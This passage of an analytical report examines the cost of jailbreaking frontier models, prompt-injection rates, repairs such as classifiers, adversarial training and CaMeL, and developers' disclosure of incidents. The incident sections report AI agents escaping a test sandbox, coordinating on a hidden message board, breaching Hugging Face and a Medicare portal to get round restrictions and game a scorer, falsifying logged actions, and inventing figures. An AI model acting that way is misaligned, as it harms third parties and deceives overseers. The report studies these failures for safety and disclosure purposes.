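|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

More than three quarters of the hand-built attacks were universal against Grok 4.5, and nearly half were against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap between the two pairs of models is too large to be luck, and the red-teamer did not tailor the attacks to any one model. Hand-built attacks mostly exploited the same weak points as random ones, but more successfully. Across the ten combinations of weak model and domain, the success rates of the two kinds of attack had a rank correlation of 0.93. The two developers could therefore probably have found most of these weak points with a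 cheap random search.

The dollar figures need more caution. For the two weak models, Timm and colleagues divided their spending by the number of universal jailbreaks they found, but an attacker needs only one, and the 63 finds may include many near-copies. They therefore also estimated what a careful attacker would spend to find and confirm one jailbreak, discounting near-copies. On this measure, Grok 4.5 costs between $102 and $206 to break, depending on the domain, and Gemini 3.1 Pro costs between $307 and $581. The $14,200 figure is a lower bound, at 95 per cent confidence, on what the same attacker would have to spend on the strong models if a universal jailbreak exists at all. The strong models are therefore at least 69 to 139 times as expensive to break as Grok 4.5, and at least 24 to 46 times as expensive as Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI's headline of "over a hundredfold" is true of some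 of these comparisons and unproven for others.

Biology is an exception, because no attack was universal there against any of the four models, so the lower bound of $14,200 applies to all of them. This is hard to reconcile with FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which claims that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain. The previous version, Grok 4.3, had ten hand-built universal jailbreaks in biology. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many of these as Grok 4.3, or more. Whatever xAI changed to protect biology apparently did not carry over to chemistry or explosives.

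These prices cover only the charges for using the models, not the work of building FAR.AI's toolkit or the cost of replacing banned accounts, so a beginner would pay more. But $14,200 is not much money for a government or an organised criminal group.

Finding no working attacks in a sample also doesn't rule them out. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the true share of working attacks could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95 per cent confidence. Among 100 million combinations, that would be up to 300,000 universal jailbreaks. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentions a universal jailbreak from outside this test that obtained help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, also co-authored the leaderboard, so he has no obvious reason to play down its results.

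The counts for the two weak models are probably too low. An automated judge decided whether each attack had succeeded, and on 600 responses that people also labelled, it missed 23.6 per cent of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged only 2.3 per cent of the other responses. However, neither the judge nor the people checked whether the model's dangerous advice was correct, and a jailbreak can make a model less competent. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that one attack reduced Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 per cent, while another reduced it only to 49 per cent. Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this loss of competence disappears as models become more capable, so developers should not rely on it.

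Attackers can also look for a model with weaker safeguards. When the FAR.AI team needed harmful answers to use as a marking scheme, they got them from a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a fifth model outside the comparison. A user whom Claude Fable 5 refused could do the same.

### The price of a prompt injection

For prompt injection, testers usually report how often an attacker succeeds within a set number of attempts. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems and runs public attack competitions, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker later in 2026. iAfrica, citing TechCrunch, reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best: attackers compromised them 2.3 and 2.5 per cent of the time within 15 attacks. Anthropic's models were close behind, and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3 per cent. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* also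 reports 64.7 per cent for Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot.

Google therefore had one of the weakest models in FAR.AI's test of jailbreaks and the two strongest in Gray Swan's test of prompt injection. The models belong to different generations, so Google may have improved. The two tests also concern different mechanisms, and a company can do well on one while neglecting the other. Nvidia helped Gray Swan develop 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks, but there is no sign that this influenced the result, since Nvidia's own model came last for prompt injection.

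Fifteen attacks is a small number for someone who can send thousands of emails. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes an earlier Gray Swan test of that model, in which attackers succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with a hundred. If the attempts had been fully independent, the rate after a hundred would have been 99 per cent. Additional safeguards help, but less than one might hope. VentureBeat took figures from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, in a setting where the model operates a graphical interface. By the 200th attempt, attackers had broken through 78.6 per cent of the time without the safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them.

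### What a fixed set of attacks can miss

FAR.AI chose its attacks in advance and deliberately left out those that adapt to the target's answers, which Timm and colleagues describe as powerful but often more complex and expensive. This is a serious omission for judging how secure the two strong models are, because attackers who adapt to a particular defence have beaten most published defences. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rapid Response* that many were beaten within hours of release.

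Test results can depend heavily on the attacker's strength, even when the model and the task stay the same. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an AI system of the same name that OpenAI trained to attack other models. In one set of prompt-injection scenarios, human red-teamers succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 13 per cent of the scenarios and GPT-Red in 84 per cent. The human figure alone would have made GPT-5.1 look fairly robust. OpenAI also writes that its latest models score close to the maximum on the common robustness benchmarks, yet GPT-Red could break nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5.

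In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested closed models for Cisco with single requests and with longer conversations, and the models ranked differently on the two tests. A developer that chose its test after seeing the results could therefore pick the one on which its model did better.

Competitions avoid part of the problem because participants keep inventing new attacks. NIST, the US standards agency, considers them a unique way to assess how secure AI systems are under attack. Zou (2025), in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, reports that participants on Gray Swan's platform made 50 agents violate their policies 60,000 times, or about once in every 25 conversations. Between 15 and 50 per cent of the attacks also worked on other models. This is direct evidence for transferable flaws, which Longpre and Appel had inferred from the way companies build their models. Dziemian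 (2026) describes a later competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models and found none immune.

Competitions are good for showing that a model can be broken. They are less useful for comparing two versions of a safeguard, because participants put more effort into some targets than others and learn as they go. A fixed set of attacks is often better for measuring a repair, as long as nobody takes a high score as proof of security.

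### Updating a classifier

The simplest repair is to retrain the classifier that guards the model, without changing the model itself. Peng and colleagues tested this in 2024 on three models that are now long out of date. They assumed that a developer notices a jailbreak only after it has succeeded. A second model then writes up to 1,000 variations of the jailbreak, aimed at other harmful requests, and the developer retrains the classifier on these variations and ordinary requests.

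The experiment covered six jailbreaking strategies. After the classifier had learned from a single example of each, the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies fell by a factor of more than 240. For modified versions that the classifier had not seen, it fell by a factor of more than 15. Much of the improvement came from the variations used in the update. Without them, attacks succeeded about 12 per cent of the time after the update, compared with about 1.3 per cent with the full number of variations.

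Retraining barely increased refusals of ordinary requests, because Peng and colleagues set the classifier's threshold to keep those refusals roughly constant. They acknowledge that this result may be somewhat optimistic. The ordinary requests in the training data came from the same collection of conversations that they used to measure refusals, so the classifier may have learned the peculiarities of that collection.

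The experiment measures the response in examples rather than days, so it doesn't show how long a developer would need to receive a report, then retrain, test and deploy the classifier. The modified attacks were also planned in advance, and nobody studied the updated classifier and then tried to defeat it. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how the response works may be able to exploit it. With this method, some attacks will also succeed before the repair, which is tolerable if an attacker needs weeks of help from the model but much less so if a single answer could do great damage.

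Anthropic, which also retrained a classifier for Claude Fable 5, designed its classifiers to be easy to update. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a model generates training examples from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. When a new threat appears, the developer can change the list, generate new examples and retrain the classifier.

But more examples can't teach a classifier to use information it never receives. In Anthropic's first system, one classifier checked the user's request and another checked the model's answer. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could exploit this separation, because some dangerous exchanges look harmless when either half is read alone. This was a design flaw, since retraining either classifier would have blocked particular attacks and left others open. Their remedy was a classifier that reads the answer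 together with the request.

Paid red-teamers attacked the old system and three newer ones, trying to obtain answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per 100,000 attempts | Share of real requests refused | Computing cost (old system = 100) |
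|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap first check, then a stronger classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final version, which also reads the model's internal activity | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final version has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on very few vulnerabilities. If it were no better than the old system, the expected number of high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts would be between three and four, and there would be about a 12 per cent chance of seeing one or none. The three newer systems together had 8 in 993,000 attempts, less than half the old rate, which is more convincing evidence of improvement. This comparison is also imperfect, because Anthropic changed the questions and the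 rewards between trials.

Four attacks got the old system to answer all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work each. One attack did the same to the second system, after 100 hours. The paid participants found no such universal jailbreaks for the last two systems, despite spending an estimated 1,736 hours on the final one. However, experts working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the third system, with considerable effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues mention this only in a footnote. It deserves more prominence, because it means that the paid participants' failure to find a universal jailbreak did not rule one out.

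They emphasise that the final version refuses 0.05 per cent of real requests, compared with 0.38 per cent for the system Anthropic described in 2025. In their own comparison, however, the old design refuses only 0.073 per cent, so the change of design explains only a small part of the difference. A rate of 0.05 per cent is 500 refusals per million requests. Some of these will have been correct, so fewer people were wrongly blocked.

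The papers on the first and final systems came out about a year apart, and part of that time went into making the classifiers cheaper. Everyone who wrote the second paper works at Anthropic. FAR.AI's failure to break Claude Fable 5 is some independent evidence that Anthropic's safeguards have become much stronger, but it doesn't show which change was responsible.

### Training the model on the attacks

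A developer can also train the model to resist known attacks. OpenAI automated both the search for attacks and the training against them. It trained GPT-Red alongside a group of defending models, rewarding GPT-Red for each successful attack and the defenders for resisting while still completing their tasks. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks. OpenAI then used these attacks to train GPT-5.6, but keeps GPT-Red inside the company.

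The reported gains are large. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a new class of direct prompt injection that succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time against GPT-5.1 but succeeds less than 10 per cent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark of direct prompt injection, GPT-5.6 Sol fails a sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. Only 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's own direct attacks succeed.

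OpenAI made these measurements itself, without a controlled experiment. GPT-5.6 differs from its predecessors in many ways besides this training, so a proper control would be an otherwise identical model not trained on GPT-Red's attacks. Testing with GPT-Red also favours a model trained on its attacks, even though OpenAI used scenarios that were new to both. A different attacker, human or automated, might find weaknesses that GPT-Red misses.

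Indirect attacks, which arrive in documents, web pages and tool output, remain much more successful than direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports average success rates for indirect attacks of 3.77 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32 per cent against its sister model Terra and 2.94 per cent against another, Luna. The rate for Sol is about 75 times the rate for direct attacks. It is also more relevant to an assistant that reads strangers' emails, because the strangers cannot type into the chat.

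OpenAI claims that the training did not affect the model's ordinary abilities or make it refuse legitimate requests, but publishes no refusal rates. This makes the repair hard to compare with Anthropic's classifiers, whose refusal rate is public.

Over the course of half a year, OpenAI trained a series of increasingly strong attackers, used them on each new model from GPT-5.3 onwards, and then gave GPT-Red as much computing power as some of its largest training runs of this kind. Smaller updates between major models are also possible. For example, OpenAI retrained the model behind its Atlas web browser and strengthened the surrounding safeguards after its automated testing uncovered a new class of prompt injection.

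Even so, OpenAI found new threats as it scaled up the attacker. Training does not separate instructions from data. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) argues more generally that training provides no formal guarantee and remains vulnerable to attackers who adapt.

### Separating instructions from data

David C's comparison with SQL injection suggests a more thorough repair, in which software keeps untrusted text away from the part of the system that issues commands. CaMeL, a design for AI agents, does roughly this. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describe how it works.

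Suppose a user asks an assistant to find the latest invoice in their inbox and forward it to their accountant. One model sees only this request and writes a short program that searches the inbox, picks out the invoice and sends it to the accountant. A second model reads the emails and extracts what the program needs, but cannot use tools. An interpreter (the software that runs the program) tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it against a set of rules before every action. If an email contains a planted instruction to send the invoice to somebody else, it may mislead the second model. But that model cannot add a step to the program, and the interpreter can block anything from being sent to an address that came from an untrusted email.

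On AgentDojo, a standard collection of tasks and attacks for AI agents, CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks while completing a comparable share of the tasks, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* also describes it as much more secure than filtering the available tools or marking untrusted text, but reports a "comparatively modest" loss of usefulness. AgentDojo has the weaknesses of any fixed test, but these matter less for CaMeL than for a trained model. CaMeL's security comes mainly from limits on what the second model can do, and those limits hold however an attacker words the email.

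The repair reduces the assistant's usefulness more by making some tasks impossible than by causing it to refuse requests. If the user says "do whatever my manager's email asks", no one can write the program for that task before reading the email. The assistant must then either let the email determine its actions, which reopens the flaw, or stop and ask. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that the loss will shrink as models become better at planning and writing code, but even a model that plans better would face this choice.

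CaMeL also leaves open attacks that corrupt the data without changing the program's actions. In David C's recruiter example, the program would read each CV, score it and list the best candidates. Hidden text in a CV could still make the second model report a high score, and the program would then run as intended but recommend the wrong person. CaMeL would stop that candidate from making the system email confidential files, which is the more dangerous attack, but the recruiter would still need to check the shortlist.

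A sound repair such as CaMeL may spread slowly, as the fix for SQL injection did. Retraining a model or a hosted classifier protects every customer at once, but CaMeL surrounds the model, so each company that has built an agent must rebuild its own product to adopt it.

### Withdrawing a feature or a model

A developer with no adequate repair can switch off what the attacker is exploiting. OpenAI tested GPT-Red on an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order another item worth more than $100 and offer it at the same price, and to cancel another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the flaws, and new safeguards are being tested. In the meantime, an operator could follow David C's advice to limit the damage and remove the agent's ability to change prices and cancel orders.

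Nobody seems to have published a controlled trial of such withdrawals. The closest evidence is a comparison VentureBeat reports for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, a prompt injection failed in all 200 attempts. When the model could operate a graphical interface and reason at length, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time without added safeguards. This suggests that removing the interface could prevent many attacks, but the two settings differ in several respects, so the interface may not account for the whole difference.

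A developer can quickly withdraw a feature or model from a hosted service, but every legitimate user then loses it. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 only days after its launch because of an alleged jailbreak. If traffic is constant, withdrawing a model for four and a half hours blocks about as many requests as a classifier with a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent blocks in a year. Developers can therefore justify a short withdrawal for a severe flaw, but hardly a withdrawal for every new jailbreak.

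Temporarily withdrawing a feature doesn't fix the flaw, which is still there when the feature returns. Meanwhile, attackers can switch to other models, and FAR.AI's results suggest that they could easily find a vulnerable one. For example, someone who wants instructions for making explosives can try another chatbot if the first is withdrawn. Withdrawing one narrow permission from an agent avoids most of this problem, because the attacker wanted to misuse that particular agent.

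### Why nobody can repair open-weight copies

All these repairs require the developer to control the system that people use, which is not the case for downloaded open-weight models. The developer can publish a more resistant version, but an attacker has good reason to keep running the old one. Anyone who has the parameters can also remove the model's refusals by training it further.

Classifiers do not solve the problem, because they are separate programs and whoever runs the model can choose not to use them. Someone who wants harmful help will leave them out, so a published jailbreak will keep working indefinitely on an attacker's own copy of the model.

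Honest users of open-weight models are in a better position because they want the safeguards to work. A company that runs such a model in a customer-service agent can make it more resistant to prompt injection by installing a new version, adding classifiers or building something like CaMeL around it. But the company has to hear about the flaw and do the work itself. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, told TechCrunch that a company hosting such a model wants to know that it has "reasonable alignment built in" by default. Many of these companies start at a disadvantage, since open-weight models were generally more vulnerable than closed ones in the tracker's results.

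### How fast developers can fix jailbreaks

Google does not think disclosure programmes are the right way to deal with jailbreaks, because fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who quote this reason, reply that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

The experiment by Peng and colleagues supports the reply, at least for a first repair, because one example of each strategy was enough to make even modified attacks much less successful. The FAR.AI results also support it. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, every weakness the team found belongs to a known class of attack, and other developers already use defences against these classes in their products. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was vulnerable to 249 universal jailbreaks that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both resisted.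 The need for long-term research does not explain that difference very well, since Google's competitors had already done much of the work.

But Google is right that a lasting repair takes time. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards to more than a year of repeated testing and improvement. Anthropic had to change what its classifiers take as input, and OpenAI needed several generations of models to reduce the success rate of one class of attack from above 95 per cent to below 10. A competitor can copy the published ideas faster than their inventors developed them, but it still has to fit them to its own models and test them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have not measured how many days a repair takes. The phrase "a few examples" describes how much data a classifier needs, which is only one factor in when customers are safe.

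The two sides are mostly talking about different repairs. A developer that already has a classifier can probably block a reported class of jailbreaks quickly, though imperfectly. A developer without one must build it first. Removing the underlying weakness may take a year or longer. Google's argument is therefore a good reason to expect slow progress on the full remedy, but not to turn reports away. A developer cannot begin the quick repair until somebody shows it an example, and it will need new examples for any further round of partial repair.

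## Incidents: who has exploited flaws before they were repaired

If no researcher reports a flaw, a developer may first learn of it when someone is already exploiting it. Known exploiters include curious users, criminals, state groups, armed groups and AI agents that acted outside their authority. The evidence about them is very uneven. Investigators have transcripts from the agents and can compare them with a victim's own records. For criminals and armed groups, supporters of better disclosure cite brief, second-hand reports.

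### People who get past safeguards

Many people who find jailbreaks post them on X, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who blame the confidentiality agreements of bounty programmes. A jailbreak that somebody posts under their own account is easy to attribute, but the harm it does is much harder to determine. Barton-Cooper and Gleave do not trace any particular attack to such a post, so the link from curious users to later misuse is plausible but unproven. A New York Times article, reprinted in The Spokesman-Review as *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, reports that other people keep their jailbreaks secret so that AI companies will not close the loophole before they can use it. Reinhold expected this behaviour of the most dangerous attackers of ordinary software.

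Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks in hacking, but they name no group, victim or date. Without these details, readers cannot judge how certain the attribution is, or whether the hackers could have done the same damage with ordinary tools.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave give Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist organisation, as their example of an armed group. It reportedly trains its members in jailbreaking so that they can troubleshoot weapons, design new explosive devices and plan attacks. Some former members also said that the group would be willing to use chemical or biological weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add no evidence of their own to these reports. Even if the reports are accurate, they are better evidence of what the group wants than of what it has obtained from a model, because a fighter who gets past a safeguard may still receive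 instructions that do not work.

The best-known state case is that of the group Anthropic calls GTG-1002. According to The Spokesman-Review, Anthropic's monitoring revealed that hackers sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about 30 companies and government agencies. The number of successful break-ins may be much lower.

Anthropic made the attribution. It can see what an account asked for and what the model did, so it is well placed to know that somebody used Claude for hacking. Linking the hackers to a government takes other evidence, which outsiders cannot easily check, so that part of the claim is less certain.

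The case also somewhat supports using several control mechanisms at once, since monitoring detected misuse that the model's training had failed to prevent, though only after the hackers had started work. Monitoring also doesn't help against someone who switches to an open-weight model. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told the New York Times that people can now strip such a model's guardrails from a phone.

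### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face caught and contained the attack, reported it to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company had reconstructed more than 17,000 events and concluded that the attacker was an autonomous AI system, but did not know which model powered it. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

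This attribution is about as certain as an attribution can be. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with another company. During its own investigation, Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and found the same storage account and the address of an OpenAI server.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests how well models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking to measure the models' full ability. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories.

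Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

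Many of the agents were working on tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. The agents looked for ways to make the automated scorer accept a false solution, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked. The attack could not have improved their scores, because OpenAI's scorer did not run the check they were trying to defeat.

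### Which controls failed

The sandbox failed to keep the agents off the internet, and the separation between agents also failed. OpenAI had given the agents a shared credential for a service that supplied them with software packages, and this permission let them set up their first message board without exploiting any flaw. The model's training also failed to keep the agents from joining the attack, although Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had identified it in their reasoning as unethical and outside their task.

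Monitoring worked better than the response. An internal team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and the board. The on-call staff advised against stopping the test, saying there was no need. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the package service, responders discovered that the agents had taken administrator control of it. They took the service offline, blocked the known flaws and, on 6 July, reported one of them to JFrog, which makes the software.

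Testing resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents had a new message board and had reached the internet through another flaw in the same service.

Each flaw in JFrog's software was an implementation bug that JFrog could correct. But the sandbox had a design flaw, because it depended on a service that needed an outside connection. Any new bug in that service could open another way out. OpenAI later removed the service from this research environment. If it had recognised the design flaw on 5 July, it might have removed the service before the attack. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

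OpenAI also claims that its product guardrails would have detected the attack as unsafe, but the test ran without them, so they did not protect Hugging Face. Developers that switch off some controls to measure a model's ability need the remaining ones to be stronger than usual.

Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI for the investigation. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note in the text. They did not examine how OpenAI detected and handled the breach, so the account of the missed warnings is OpenAI's own, although a company has little reason to invent embarrassing failures.

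### How long victims waited

OpenAI's second large incident took much longer to become public. On 18 June 2026, one of its agents gained access to non-public files behind the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal. The agent was researching public spending on medicine for an internal test and got around restrictions after the portal denied it some information, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. The government believes the agent accessed no personal information.

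OpenAI found the Medicare portal breach on 11 August and emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on 10 September. The government announced the breach on 24 September. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on OpenAI's statement and the Guardian's reporting, reports that OpenAI found the activity while reviewing older tests because of the Hugging Face breach.

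The table compares the two breaches with OpenAI's handling of the flaw in JFrog's software that agents exploited in June.

| Case (all 2026) | Event | OpenAI discovers it | Affected company or agency told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in JFrog's package service | 26 June | 5 July | 6 July | By 26 August |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI |
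| Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August | 10 September | 24 September |

OpenAI told JFrog within about a day of the discovery, and told Hugging Face on the day it linked its agents to the breach. Australia waited 84 days, because OpenAI didn't know about the breach for the first 54 and then took another 30 to tell the government. One reason for the difference may be that Hugging Face had already announced an attack, which gave OpenAI's staff something to compare their evidence with, while the Australian government had noticed nothing. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation will also examine why its own systems missed the breach.

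More time passed after the email arrived. OpenAI had sent it to a public inbox for researchers' vulnerability reports, which Services Australia checked once a day. The agency read it on 11 September, told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity authority, on 15 September, and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. The inbox would have been the right place for an outside researcher to report a weakness in the portal, but OpenAI also had to tell the government that its own agent had broken in, which warranted a phone call to somebody senior.

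Other developers besides OpenAI have also been slow to disclose incidents. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed breaches during misconfigured tests that dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The public learned of the earliest breaches at least three months after they happened. Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have also reported incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

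### What a developer owes outsiders

In ordinary coordinated disclosure, the finder, the vendor and the attacker are different parties. In the Medicare case, OpenAI ran the agent that broke in and was also the first to learn of the break-in. Services Australia bore the consequences, and only it could repair the portal. An embargo is usually meant to keep attackers from learning of a flaw before the people who can fix it, which gives OpenAI no reason to keep the flaw from Services Australia.

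OpenAI says it delayed because it wanted to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete. This reason has some merit, because early findings are often wrong, and a false alarm could make an agency shut down a service that people need. A developer that reviews thousands of old test runs may also find many suspicious events that turn out to be harmless.

These are good reasons to label a finding as preliminary, but they hardly justify a month of silence, and OpenAI now accepts that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. A victim that gets an early warning can preserve its logs, replace its passwords, look for other intruders and close the flaw if it is still open. In the embargo model, if attackers need 180 days on average to find such a flaw, the chance that they find it is about 15 per cent during a 30-day delay and about 37 per cent over the full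 84 days. These numbers are only illustrative, but the victim bears all of this risk for as long as the developer decides to wait.

The case for telling the public immediately is weaker, because attackers can also learn from a public notice. Other developers may need a private warning before that notice, because their agents could escape a similar sandbox in the same way.

I think the duty to warn a known victim should therefore start when the developer has credible evidence of a breach, even if it does not understand the cause. Legal duties to report incidents may set other deadlines.

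### OpenAI's reporting framework

In early September, outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective revealed that AI agents had made roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. In response, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

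It published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September. OpenAI uses "misalignment" for behaviour that does not fit a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes the procedure. Any employee can flag a possible incident. The safety and alignment teams then establish what happened, what they still do not know, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to publish. They assign the case to one of three tracks:

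- If a case needs little further investigation, OpenAI aims to publish within six business days.
- If it needs a minor investigation, the target is 12 business days.
- If it is complex, for example because OpenAI may have to notify a third party, there is no fixed deadline.

The main audience is the public. Rai explains in *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems* that security, legal and responsible-disclosure requirements come first in serious incidents that involve third parties. OpenAI also wants to eventually share serious incidents with the US government and is working on proposals for how to do so.

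The framework improves on earlier practice in at least two ways. First, OpenAI is now prepared to publish some incidents before it has finished investigating or repairing the problem. It admits that its disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, because it often waited until it could combine several findings in one report. Second, any employee can now flag an incident. This could have helped in May, when one team saw the message board but the leaders who later handled the July outage did not grasp its significance. It would have helped less on 27 June, when responders investigated but misjudged what they found.

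However, the deadlines apply only to the simpler cases. OpenAI says the Hugging Face breach would have gone on the track for large investigations (The Korea Times, *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*, 2026). The Medicare breach would almost certainly have gone there too. OpenAI told Australia about that breach just over 20 business days after discovering it, and the published targets would not have made it act sooner. A separate deadline for warning victims, perhaps of a day or two, would fix this without forcing OpenAI to publish an unfinished investigation.

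OpenAI released six reports with the framework. One described a model that used an exposed access key without authorisation and then invented the figures it had failed to find. None of the six concerned Medicare, although OpenAI had emailed Services Australia six days earlier. OpenAI may have had good reasons to wait while the agency investigated. Still, the case shows that a voluntary framework can produce prompt reports about minor incidents while the public hears of a serious one from somebody else.

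The framework is also limited mainly to what models do without authorisation, so a criminal's successful jailbreak might never lead to a report. Future reports will include failures of existing safety measures, which could be read to cover jailbreaks, but OpenAI's own staff decide what to publish.

### What incident records miss

The number of recorded incidents depends on how many happen and on what share people detect and report. Suppose a developer detects one incident in five and publishes half of those it detects. Ten published incidents would then mean that about 100 happened. If the developer doubled its detection rate, it would publish about 20, even if its models behaved the same way. A developer that publishes more incidents may therefore be safer than one that publishes fewer.

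Detection is incomplete. OpenAI did not notice the Medicare breach for almost eight weeks, and the Australian government did not notice it until OpenAI's email. Exploiters can also damage the record. In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified some of the recorded actions, though only on a small scale. Developers should keep their logs where the agents cannot change them.

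Underreporting is harder to measure because outsiders can't distinguish an unreported incident from one that never happened. The wiki posts became public only because outsiders found them. Criminals with a working jailbreak have strong reason to keep quiet, and their victims may not know that an AI system was involved. The published record therefore probably overrepresents developers' own tests, which leave transcripts, relative to criminal use.

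*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents to include events that could have caused harm as well as those that did. A record limited to actual harm would have begun with Hugging Face, but this broader definition also covers the forbidden internet access in May. Reporting that access might have led somebody to examine the package service before July.

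Most records also leave out failed attempts and harmless runs, so nobody can calculate how often a control mechanism fails. OpenAI warns that its six reports do not show how common misalignment is. The Hugging Face investigation, unusually, gives some of the missing numbers. If "tens of thousands" of agents means at least 20,000, no more than about 6 per cent of them used the message board, which suggests that most agents stayed within their limits or never found a way past them. But of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was gathering pace, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in, which suggests that those limits mattered a great deal once an agent had found the others.

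## Surveys: what developers' reporting policies accept

A developer's reporting policy sets out what outsiders may test, where to send a report and what they get in return. Most policies are public, so researchers can compare hundreds of them, which they cannot do with developers' private correspondence.

### The policies of 264 companies

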